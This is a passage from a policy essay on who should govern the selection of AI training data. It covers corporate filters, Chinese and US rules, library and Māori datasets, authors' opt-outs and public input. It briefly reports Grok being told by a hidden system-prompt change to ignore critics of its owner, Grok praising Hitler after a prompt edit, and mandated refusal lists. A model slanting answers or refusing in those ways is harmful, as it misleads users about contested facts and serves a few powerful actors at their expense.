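A right of challenge would let those people start the process themselves. Libraries let readers challenge individual books. A developer couldn't hold a hearing for each of several billion pages, but it could accept challenges to a filtering rule. For example, speakers of Gronings might submit 50 good pages that a language detector had rejected as bad Dutch. The developer would then have a fixed time to change the rule or defend it in writing. A successful challenge would affect only the next corpus. Someone other than the developer would have to make the final decision, because otherwise the developer would be both the actor being held to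 account and the forum judging it.

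## Should companies or governments decide?

A developer currently has the final say over its corpus unless a government has taken some of that power. China's government tells companies what to keep out and how to check for it, while the US government has mainly used its influence as a customer.

### Who decides inside a company

Published documents describe filters in much more detail than they describe the people who approved them. In the papers on DCLM, FineWeb and Olmo 3, the researchers who ran the training experiments also chose the filters, mostly by comparing benchmark scores. The largest companies publish nothing as detailed, and lawsuits have sometimes revealed more about their managers' role in these decisions than the companies have.

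In January 2025, authors suing Meta over copyright quoted an internal memo in a court filing. According to the memo, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen, a library of pirated books, after "escalation to MZ". The plaintiffs take MZ to be Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Engineers presumably set most thresholds, such as a minimum page length, without asking anyone so senior, because those choices are unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

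A few open resources also carry one team's choices into other developers' models. DeepMind's 2021 rules on repetition and stop words became part of the filter for the Falcon models. *Alignment Pretraining* trained its models on DCLM text and fine-tuned them on Olmo 3's examples, some of which GPT-4.1 had written. Sharing saves money and lets outsiders inspect the text. But when a popular corpus leaves out a kind of writing, developers who use it can exclude that writing without ever considering whether they should.

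### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Most companies present curation as engineering, but Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has openly claimed the authority to correct what other people have written. In a post on June 20, 2025, he said that xAI's model would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He also asked users to submit "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements (Business Today, 2025).

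Other developers, such as the Olmo 3 and DataEvolve teams, also use models to rewrite training text. Musk's plan was much broader, and he would have made the final decision on what counted as an error. The plan was also somewhat circular, because the model meant to correct the corpus had learned from uncorrected text.

xAI released Grok 4 the following month. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that it came without a system card, a document that describes a model's testing and risks. A later card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what xAI had done about it. The company's California summary names only broad groups of data, so it doesn't show whether any Grok model has learned from a rewritten corpus.

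The nearest public result is Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by Grok. xAI launched it in October 2025 with many articles adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can compare the two page by page, which they couldn't do with a private training corpus.

The best-documented attempts to steer Grok changed its instructions, which is quicker than changing its training data. According to The Decoder, an xAI employee changed the system prompt in February 2025 so that Grok would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorised. Ball and Hackemann describe a later instruction to be more "politically incorrect", after which Grok praised Hitler. A developer can reverse a system prompt change in minutes, but undoing a rewritten corpus would mean retraining the model.

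### The case for and against company control

Companies can fairly claim competence in selecting training text, because a developer can train models with and without a filter and compare the results. Such tests are more reliable than intuition, as the DCLM team found when human judgements of quality did little to help it pick text. But experiments can only show how to reach a goal that someone has already chosen.

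Developers also have to answer for what their models do, since people harmed by a model's advice can try to sue them. This is a good reason to let developers refuse text they consider dangerous. But the threat of lawsuits does much less to protect harmless text, because hardly anyone can sue over a dialect that a model never learned. A company that fears lawsuits will therefore tend to remove too much, just as Qing officials found it safer to report too many books.

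A company's power is also easier to escape than a government's. Customers can switch to another model, but a bad law imposes the same mistake on every company it covers. Ball and Hackemann add that the US constitution would probably stop the government from forcing companies to censor models, though it might also protect a private owner who slants a model.

However, nobody elected the staff who set the thresholds, and most of the people whose writing they remove aren't the company's customers and have no way to appeal. Readers in Llano County could at least question the library's reasons in court, but the retired nurse wouldn't even find out that a filter had dropped her page. Choosing another company's model wouldn't help her either if that company applied a similar filter to the same crawl.

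### What governments can ask for

Governments use at least four kinds of measure, which leave companies with very different amounts of freedom.

| Measure | Example | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Banning content | China's ban on output that incites subversion | Leave the Chinese market |
| Requiring content | China's demand for "core socialist values" | Leave the Chinese market |
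| Setting conditions for buying | The US order on "woke AI" | Sell the same model to other customers |
| Requiring disclosure | The EU's training data summary | Keep its selection criteria and describe its sources |

A rule for one market can affect users elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann point out that adapting a model for each region costs money, so a company may apply the strictest government's rules to everyone. A large customer's conditions could also end up affecting other users, particularly if they concern the pretraining corpus, because few companies would pretrain a second model for one buyer.

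### China's rules for training data

China's internet regulator introduced measures for generative AI services in August 2023. They require companies to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. The rules for output are more openly political. Ball and Hackemann quote bans on threats to the socialist system and on "harming the nation's image".

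A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for the general duties. A company must assess each source before collecting from it, and can't use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. People must then check at least 4,000 texts drawn at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass. The company must also use keyword lists and classifiers to check at least a tenth of the corpus, with a pass rate of at least 98%. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

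A 96% pass rate still allows a lot of forbidden text. If Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents passed at exactly that rate, about 126 million of them would break the rules. The government also requires companies to test the finished model.

The standard requires at least 2,000 test questions, along with at least 500 that the model should refuse. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the numbers are much larger in practice, with 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The standard also requires at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't comply by making its model avoid the subject of China altogether.

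The Chinese state also supplies text. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of material that party leaders consider safe for training. In 2023, Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, where many developers get open datasets. An approved corpus may influence companies more than a ban, because it saves them the work of guessing what officials will accept.

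China's system has some merits as regulation. The standard states its categories and pass rates, which is more than most Western companies do for their own filters. Many of the categories, such as privacy, would be uncontroversial elsewhere. But publishing criteria makes them easier to dispute only where people are free to do so, and the people who lose most from the political categories can't vote out the regulator's superiors or expect an independent court to overrule them.

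### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's order of July 23, 2025 doesn't tell companies what to train on. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* instructs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
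- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Its developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its output, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The exception at the end makes the order partly a disclosure rule, because companies can comply by revealing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. The order mentions training datasets only when it defines a language model, and its examples of bias concern output, such as images in which an AI model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The neutrality principle also covers only what developers do "intentionally", so a quality classifier that favoured one side's pages by accident wouldn't break it.

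The order names only one ideology, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that models shouldn't incorporate. Social scientists research and argue about both. A developer who removed that research to please the government would be choosing texts on ideological grounds. The order doesn't call for this, but it gives a cautious company little guidance on where to stop.

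The detailed guidance came in December from Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets a minimum that every agency must request:

1. a policy on acceptable uses
2. a model, system or data card
3. guidance for users
4. a way to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more information if it thinks a particular use requires it. The additional questions cover pretraining and post-training steps that affect factual accuracy, any training outside the United States, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

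### How agencies applied the order in 2026

The agencies turned two short principles into quite different contracts. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026), the Department of Energy told its buyers to ask for a description of where a model's data came from and a plan for testing and reducing bias. Failure to comply can end the contract. These terms go further than the White House minimum, under which a company might supply a card that omits the data sources.

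The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, began with stricter demands. Its spring draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated both principles and barred models from refusing lawful government requests because of a company's own policies. The rule on refusals explicitly didn't require anyone to retrain a model. The government could test models on its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret, so a company might fail a neutrality test without learning what the government had counted as neutral.

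Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised draft of the GSA's AI clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version dropped most of the neutrality language. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The word "train" could cover the choice of texts, although the clause sets no standard for choosing them. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time.

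The reaction to the changes was mostly relief. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could still reject a company for content they call "ideological". Her concern is reasonable because a company can't check its corpus against an undefined term.

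The Pentagon kept closer to the order. In a memo, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had required benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the memo alongside the objection that it is unclear what objectivity would mean in an assessment of an adversary's intentions. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes contract templates that the department issued on October 20. Buyers must obtain enough information to judge whether a model follows the principles, but can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

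Enforcement has been weaker than the written rules. Hickok's organisation and others complained to the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In March 2026, Hickok wrote that the government had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people. Hickok campaigns for stricter rules, but the complaint was a fair test of the order because it concerned the kind of output the order describes. If officials apply a neutrality rule only to companies they dislike, the rule gives them political leverage and does little for neutrality.

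### When a government has a good claim

An elected government has a mandate that no company has. It can protect people who aren't customers and set one rule for all companies, so that a careful developer doesn't lose business to a careless one. These arguments are strong for narrow dangers such as instructions for biological weapons, where a single careless company could put everyone at risk. They also support disclosure requirements. A government spending public money may also reasonably insist on accurate models.

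The same arguments are weak for political texts, because officials have an interest in what models learn about their own record. Elections are only a partial remedy, as they were for the minority of readers in Llano County. A change of government can also reverse the rules. Brookings contrasts Trump's order with President Biden's, in which Biden warned that AI could deepen existing inequities. A corpus adjusted to satisfy one of these presidents might have broken the other's rules, and pretraining a model again on a revised corpus would have been expensive.

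### When a safety filter serves a censor

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are dual-use, meaning they work equally well for good and bad purposes. A program that removes documents about nerve agents can remove documents about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre if somebody changes the list of terms, so better filters also help censors.

The paper compares three points at which a censor could intervene. Changing the system prompt or blocking finished answers is cheap and quick, but leaves the model's knowledge intact. Changes made in post-training last longer, although others can sometimes undo them. Filtering the pretraining text takes the most money and expertise and has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later.

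The *Deep Ignorance* experiments support the last point. The resistance to retraining they found would also make it harder to restore censored history. However, a famous event would probably be harder to remove than a laboratory technique, because many more documents refer to it.

Some people see jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, as protection against censorship. Ball and Hackemann compare them to software for getting around internet blocks. But a jailbreak can only draw out what the model learned in training, so it offers little protection against filtering of the corpus.

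To distinguish misuse from ordinary safety work, the paper proposes a test with two parts. A use of alignment methods counts as misuse if it does either of the following:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users, who can't see the decision or do anything about it.

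China's refusal prompts about criticism of the Party fail the first part of the test, and a hidden instruction to ignore criticism of a company's owner fails the second. Removing recipes for biological weapons passes both, because human rights law allows some limits on information to protect public safety.

The test works well for deliberate censorship but much less well for the commercial quality classifiers that remove most of the text. These classifiers serve a company's interests, and users can't see them or appeal their decisions, but users may also get a better model. Whether a classifier works at users' expense depends on what it removed, which usually only the company knows.

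Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because models without safeguards have harmed people. They recommend competition between models, public education and audits by independent experts with access to the data. They also want standard tests for political bias and missing information that outsiders can run without a company's help, because audits don't help where the government is the censor. These tests can reveal a slant or a refusal only on subjects the testers thought to include.

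Developers who stop filtering are still choosing what their models read. They accept the crawler's selection and give the most influence to whoever publishes the most, including governments that also delete criticism before anyone can save it.

However, this doesn't justify any particular filter. Outside a few dangerous subjects, keeping a doubtful text is usually safer than removing it, because later training can correct the text's influence more easily than it can restore what a filter removed.

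### Whether competition disciplines curation

The case for competition resembles the case for a free press. Ball and Hackemann cite Fisher and colleagues, who argue that users need a range of models with different slants because no single model can be neutral. This works only if the models differ and users can tell how.

Newspaper readers can compare two front pages on the same day, but someone using a language model sees only the answers to her own questions, which don't show what the corpus lacked. The documentation rarely helps. Hickok quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which describes its training data in words almost any competitor could use: "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet".

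The models are also more alike than the number of companies suggests. All four models that Toro Isaza and Kopp tested named the same novel most often, and Waight and colleagues found the same slant towards China's government in OpenAI's and Anthropic's Chinese answers. If competition reduced hidden slants, one would expect this one to shrink in newer or bigger models, but it grew. Perhaps this is because few of these companies' customers ask about politics in Chinese. In that case, competition protects only the people whose business the companies want.

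Competition works better when users can see the differences between models. An American can ask a Chinese and an American model about Taiwan and compare the replies, which is a useful check on both. This check is weaker in China, where the government has more control, because Western models aren't available there and people have less chance to compare.

Large buyers could demand the missing information. The Department of Energy's request for data sources is a start. The GSA's final clause also gives openness a small reward, since contractors don't have to pass rules on foreign control down to suppliers of a "fully open model". According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a model qualifies only if its training, validation and testing datasets are available for public inspection, so releasing the weights alone isn't enough. This exemption is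 probably too small an advantage to persuade a leading company to publish its corpus, but larger contracts could offer more.

If independent auditors published the removal rates of each developer's filters, outsiders could compare developers. A newspaper publisher or a hospital could choose a model partly on that basis, which would give companies a reason to improve. Speakers of Gronings could read the same figures, but they are too few for any company to lose much money by ignoring them.

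## Could libraries, language communities, authors or the public decide instead?

Speakers of a small language would have more influence if they chose the texts themselves instead of relying on a company's fear of losing customers, and a few communities have tried this. Libraries have released collections for training, authors have refused to let companies use their work, and Anthropic has asked members of the public to help write a model's principles. Each approach has had some success, but none has replaced the developer as the one who decides.

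### What librarians' selection brings

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 out-of-copyright books from Harvard's library, which Google began scanning in 2006. The books contain 242 billion tokens, about 4% as many as Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

A library collection has some advantages over filtered web pages. Someone decided each book was worth keeping for readers, and the catalogue usually records its title, author and date, so a developer can trace a passage to a specific book. The team also left many decisions to users. It marked 41,366 probable near-duplicates in the full collection instead of deleting them, and it released the raw scanned text along with a cleaned version.

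But Harvard's librarians chose books for a university, and the copyright rule then removed most of the recent ones. A third of the books have no usable date, and 89% of the rest date from 1820 to 1920. About 47% of the volumes are in English, and most of the others are in other Western European languages or Latin. A 19th-century traveller could publish a book about a colonised people who had far less chance to publish a reply, and a model trained on the collection would learn about that people mostly from the traveller's account.

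The team sorted the books by subject using the top level of the Library of Congress system, which dates from the 19th century. It has separate classes for military and naval science but a single class for the history of Europe, Asia, Africa and Australia. A developer who used these labels to balance a corpus would inherit these choices about what counts as a subject. Cargnelutti and colleagues acknowledge that collecting "is not always neutral" and warn that the books don't give a balanced view of any topic.

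Adding other kinds of old text helps a little. *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026) announced a companion set from the Boston Public Library with 1.47 million newspaper scans and over 16 billion tokens. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* points out that newspapers cover births, sport and advertisements as well as major events. But these issues date from 1795 to 1930, so they widen the range of subjects much more than the range of dates.

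### Proposals for a shared books collection

In *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training*, Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues (2024) argue for a shared collection of books, partly because only the richest companies can afford their own. They cite an estimate that Google spent $400 million scanning about 25 million books. Even rich companies couldn't buy permission to use most modern books, because most are out of print and it is often unclear who owns the copyright. The proposal deliberately doesn't specify a form of governance, so it leaves open who would select the books.

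Authors Alliance, an American non-profit, spent more than a year planning something similar. Its paper *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) recommends that an existing academic service run the collection, and suggests HathiTrust, a digital library that many research libraries share. The goals in its *Releasing The Public Interest Corpus Principles and Goals* (2025) include crediting authors and tracking how people reuse their books. The people consulted mainly wanted access for academic and non-profit researchers, so the largest companies would go on choosing their own texts even if the project finds the money it was still seeking in April 2026.

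Libraries also depend on outside money. Authors Alliance notes that the terms of the Google Books project sometimes limited libraries' later services more than necessary. Microsoft and OpenAI supported Institutional Books with unrestricted gifts, which can't have affected which books Harvard bought a century ago. Such gifts could matter more if a library started choosing new texts for training, because it might not want to offend a donor.

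A university may also lack a single view of what its library should do. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) lists four interests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some researchers want to train models on scholarly work, and library staff want to secure access for those researchers. The university's publishers hope to sell access to outsiders, and the people who wrote the work have interests of their own.

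### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes. It began in 1990 and has thousands of hours of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2013, a meeting of elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that led the broadcaster towards digital work. It later trained a speech recogniser because transcribing the archive by hand was too slow.

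Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) explains the licence Te Hiku wrote for this material. Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the data, not its owner. It manages the data and any tools made from them according to Māori custom, and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. Outsiders can request access, but Te Hiku won't release the data openly. It says most Māori lack the resources to profit from open technology, so open release would mainly help others. It argues that by releasing everything, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

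Te Hiku's terms are stricter than those of most open licences. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that anyone who wants to connect to Te Hiku's language software must sign a binding agreement that forbids using it for surveillance or tracking, building Māori corpora, or mining Māori data.

This approach produced a transcription tool and the first synthetic Māori voice. Te Hiku attributes much of its success in gathering recordings to the trust it had built, which a company with a crawler doesn't have. Local knowledge also helps with quality. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, found that the Māori section of a multilingual version of C4 was poor and often wasn't in Māori.

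However, the licence can't control recordings that are already online. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. Staff at Te Hiku responded with an essay titled *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The Waikato researchers found that a later version of Whisper transcribed Māori very well without extra training. They saw outside models' skill in Māori as a loss of sovereignty, but training their own large language model from scratch was far beyond their means.

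People who object have few places to complain. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Māori language governance & removal*, the user mmitchell proposed that Whisper's developers consult Māori and retrain the model without the Māori language. Someone pointed out that the request was posted on an English-only version of the model. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective rights, so Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence.

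Te Hiku's work is also expensive to sustain and has relied on government grants. In June 2026, The Spinoff reported that the national Māori radio network, which Te Hiku's chief executive chairs, had considered going to court over a possible loss of state funding for its stations.

Even a well-funded Te Hiku couldn't speak for all Māori, since its mission is to promote the language of the Far North. Te Ao Māori News (2026) quotes Te Taka Keegan, who works on a Māori voice project at Waikato, on the need for tools that speak different dialects as well as a common standard. A company that consulted only one Māori organisation could easily miss the need for dialects.

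### How BigScience shared out the choices

BigScience let many language communities contribute to one corpus. More than a thousand people took part in this one-year project, which started in May 2021 and produced BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes BLOOM's training data, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

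According to *BLOOM* (2022), any three or more fluent participants could add a further language to the project if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the team processed them. Volunteers catalogued 252 sources, many of which they found at events with local groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Native speakers helped choose the cleaning rules for each language.

Participants chose the sources for about 62% of the finished corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a corpus derived from Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for including it. BLOOM had to be comparable with earlier models, which had relied heavily on web crawls, and other researchers had stressed the importance of having a lot of text.

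The communities' choices also depended on what a crawler had already saved. Participants' suggestions and the catalogue supplied 614 website addresses, which the team looked up in Common Crawl instead of visiting the sites. It found no pages for 48 of them. After the team cleaned the data further and removed sites with less than 2 megabytes of text, 147 website datasets remained. The size limit was practical, but websites in small languages are more likely to fall below it.

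Some participants took part in the decisions but still got little text in their languages. The corpus contained 0.4 gigabytes of text in African languages, compared with 1,322 in the languages of Europe and Asia. Speakers of African languages could choose among the available sources, but giving those languages a fair share would have required money for scanning, transcription or new writing.

BigScience did better than most projects at letting outsiders check its corpus. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a website where anyone can search the corpus and flag passages that may breach privacy or copyright, although reading the full corpus requires an application. This arrangement is harder to repeat now that companies train new models every few months, because volunteers can't review a new corpus each time without pay.

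### What authors can refuse

Authors can't choose what goes into a corpus, but they can try to keep their work out of it. Murray-Rust and colleagues count opting out and copyright action among the few ways authors can state what they want at this stage.

Opting out usually means editing robots.txt, which only a website's owner can do and which a crawler can ignore. Many owners have opted out this way. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) estimated that within a year, new restrictions had closed off at least 5% of C4's tokens, and at least 28% of the tokens from its most important, actively maintained sources.

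Some authors can sell permission instead. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 each for a three-year AI licence to selected books. The publisher would receive the same amount, and authors could refuse. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its content that year, and some authors complained that nobody had asked them. Whether authors have a say can therefore depend on contracts they signed years earlier.

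Authors have also sued AI companies. Authors Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 59 American copyright cases about AI and highlights the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025, before the settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, an exception to copyright. He also held that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought but had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. The settlement provides about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to retrain its models.

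Other judges have seen the issue differently. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors hadn't produced enough evidence of harm to their market. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the court rejected fair use for a legal research tool that competed with the company whose text it had copied. Authors Alliance finds the cases encouraging for non-commercial research, the use it has in mind.

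### Whether refusal is authority over values

Under Alsup's reasoning, a company can buy a second-hand copy of a novel and scan it even if the novelist objects. This is a property rule that governs how a company may obtain a book, and payment settles the complaint. A novelist who wins a lawsuit still has no say over which other books the developer trains its model on or how often, and she cannot demand that a developer include her work.

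A group that can refuse to let its text be used comes closer to having authority over a model's values when it controls most of the text on a subject and can attach conditions to its use. Te Hiku's licence attaches such conditions to its own archive. A single novelist doesn't have that bargaining power, although a large publisher might.

Mass refusal affects what remains in a corpus, but nobody controls the result. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. Suppose reputable sites supply 90% of a collection's news pages and misinformation sites 10%. If all those blocks applied to the developer's crawler, misinformation would rise to about 20% of the remaining pages, making the corpus worse even though each reputable publisher had made a reasonable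 decision.

The effect on ability seems smaller so far. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that respecting opt-outs barely reduced general knowledge, but excluding major publishers hurt performance in biomedicine. Tests of general knowledge might not detect a change in stance, so this result doesn't settle the question about values.

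### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a model. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own.

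Polis sorted people who voted alike into two main groups. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles for training. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad behaviour to avoid.

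The team then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a standard test of social bias, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, which include age, disability and religion. The models' political leanings were similar.

Public input didn't make the model less capable and may have made it fairer. But the public had limited control, because Anthropic still chose the training prompts and the researchers decided how much agreement was enough. The method also dropped statements that divided the two groups, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so it gave Anthropic no mandate on the questions where a company most needs one.

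OpenAI ran a related exercise in 2025, in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked model replies to contentious questions. It used the results to revise parts of its specification for how models should behave. This came closer to letting the public choose training data, since rankings can serve as preference pairs. But neither company asked the public what a model should read in pretraining.

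The public could grade the pages used to train a filter. Llama 3 graded nearly half a million pages to create FineWeb-Edu's filter, and 2,500 people could grade as many if each took 200. At two minutes a page, each person would need less than seven hours. A smaller panel could review the grading instructions and decide, for instance, whether ghost stories should fail a safety check. Models trained on the pages this filter selects might well score lower on benchmarks, since human judgements of quality were of little help to the DCLM team, but people would at least know how much the public's choice had lowered the scores.

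### Comparing the candidates

The table compares these candidates with companies and governments. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above and in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Resistance to capture | Ability to act at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Strong on what raises test scores, weak on small languages | Weak, since nobody elected them | Weak against owners and large customers | Strong |
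| Governments | Good on public dangers | Strong only where people can vote them out | Weak on texts about themselves | Strong at making rules, less so at choosing texts |
| Libraries | Strong on published works and their origins | Fair, because of their public mission | Fair, but they need donors and political support | Fair, with billions of tokens but not trillions |
| Language communities | Strong on their own language | Strong within it, if speakers can replace their representatives | Fair, but many need grants | Weak without funding |
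| Authors | Strong on their own work | Strong over that work only | Weak individually, since companies can buy permission | Weak, except through mass refusal |
| Public panels | Weak at first, better after briefing | Strong if the sample is representative | Depends on who sets the questions | Good for principles, weak for individual pages |

The ability to act at scale is the hardest qualification to do without, and it favours companies. But a company can run a filter over billions of pages without having the authority to decide what the filter is for. Libraries, language communities, authors and the public are strongest on that question, at least for the texts they know.

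### Dividing the powers

Under one arrangement, developers would still select the training data, but affected groups would make certain choices within their own domain, and an outside body would hear challenges to the developers' rules.

For Gronings, the developer would still crawl the web, remove spam and set the overall mixture. A group of fluent speakers, perhaps admitted under something like BigScience's three-person rule, would name good sources, correct the language detector's mistakes and advise on how often to repeat scarce texts. Authors could still refuse to have their pages used. If the developer rejected the group's sources, the group could challenge the decision before the outside body. A public panel could advise on conflicts that no single group should settle, such as how many benchmark points to give up to serve small languages better.

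It would cost a large developer little to reserve 1% of its training corpus for texts that communities had chosen. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, that would be 59 billion tokens, far more than most small languages have online. The main expense would be paying for people's time and for digitising new material.

The hardest problem is deciding who speaks for a group. Whoever chooses which representatives to recognise gains much of the power that the arrangement was meant to share. China's government, whose state media already supply much of the Uyghur text on the web, could present an official body as the voice of Uyghur speakers and ask developers to use its sources. A religious organisation could try to have former members' accounts removed as offensive to believers. A company acting alone might have kept those accounts because it didn't care about them.

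Some limits would reduce this danger. Groups could have the right to add texts and correct errors, but not to remove what other people write about them. The outside body could recognise several groups for one language, including exiles and speakers of minority dialects, and let any of them challenge the others' choices. A group that can only add texts can still flood a small language with propaganda, so the developer would need to cap how much any one group could add.

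The arrangement also works better for languages than for moral disputes. Gronings has an identifiable community of speakers, but people on every side of the abortion debate can claim to be affected, so no group could reasonably choose the texts about it. The developer would still choose them, and the outside body could only check whether the developer's filters favoured one side.

That body would need the power to compel a company to answer, which probably requires a law. The EU's AI Office can already question and fine developers, but it belongs to the European Commission, and giving it a say over political texts would again raise the worry that governments would be judging writing about themselves. A tribunal would be safer if it published its reasons and its members served fixed terms and could not be dismissed by any single government or company. It would still have to persuade companies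 outside its territory to comply, or be able to keep their models out of a market they cared about.
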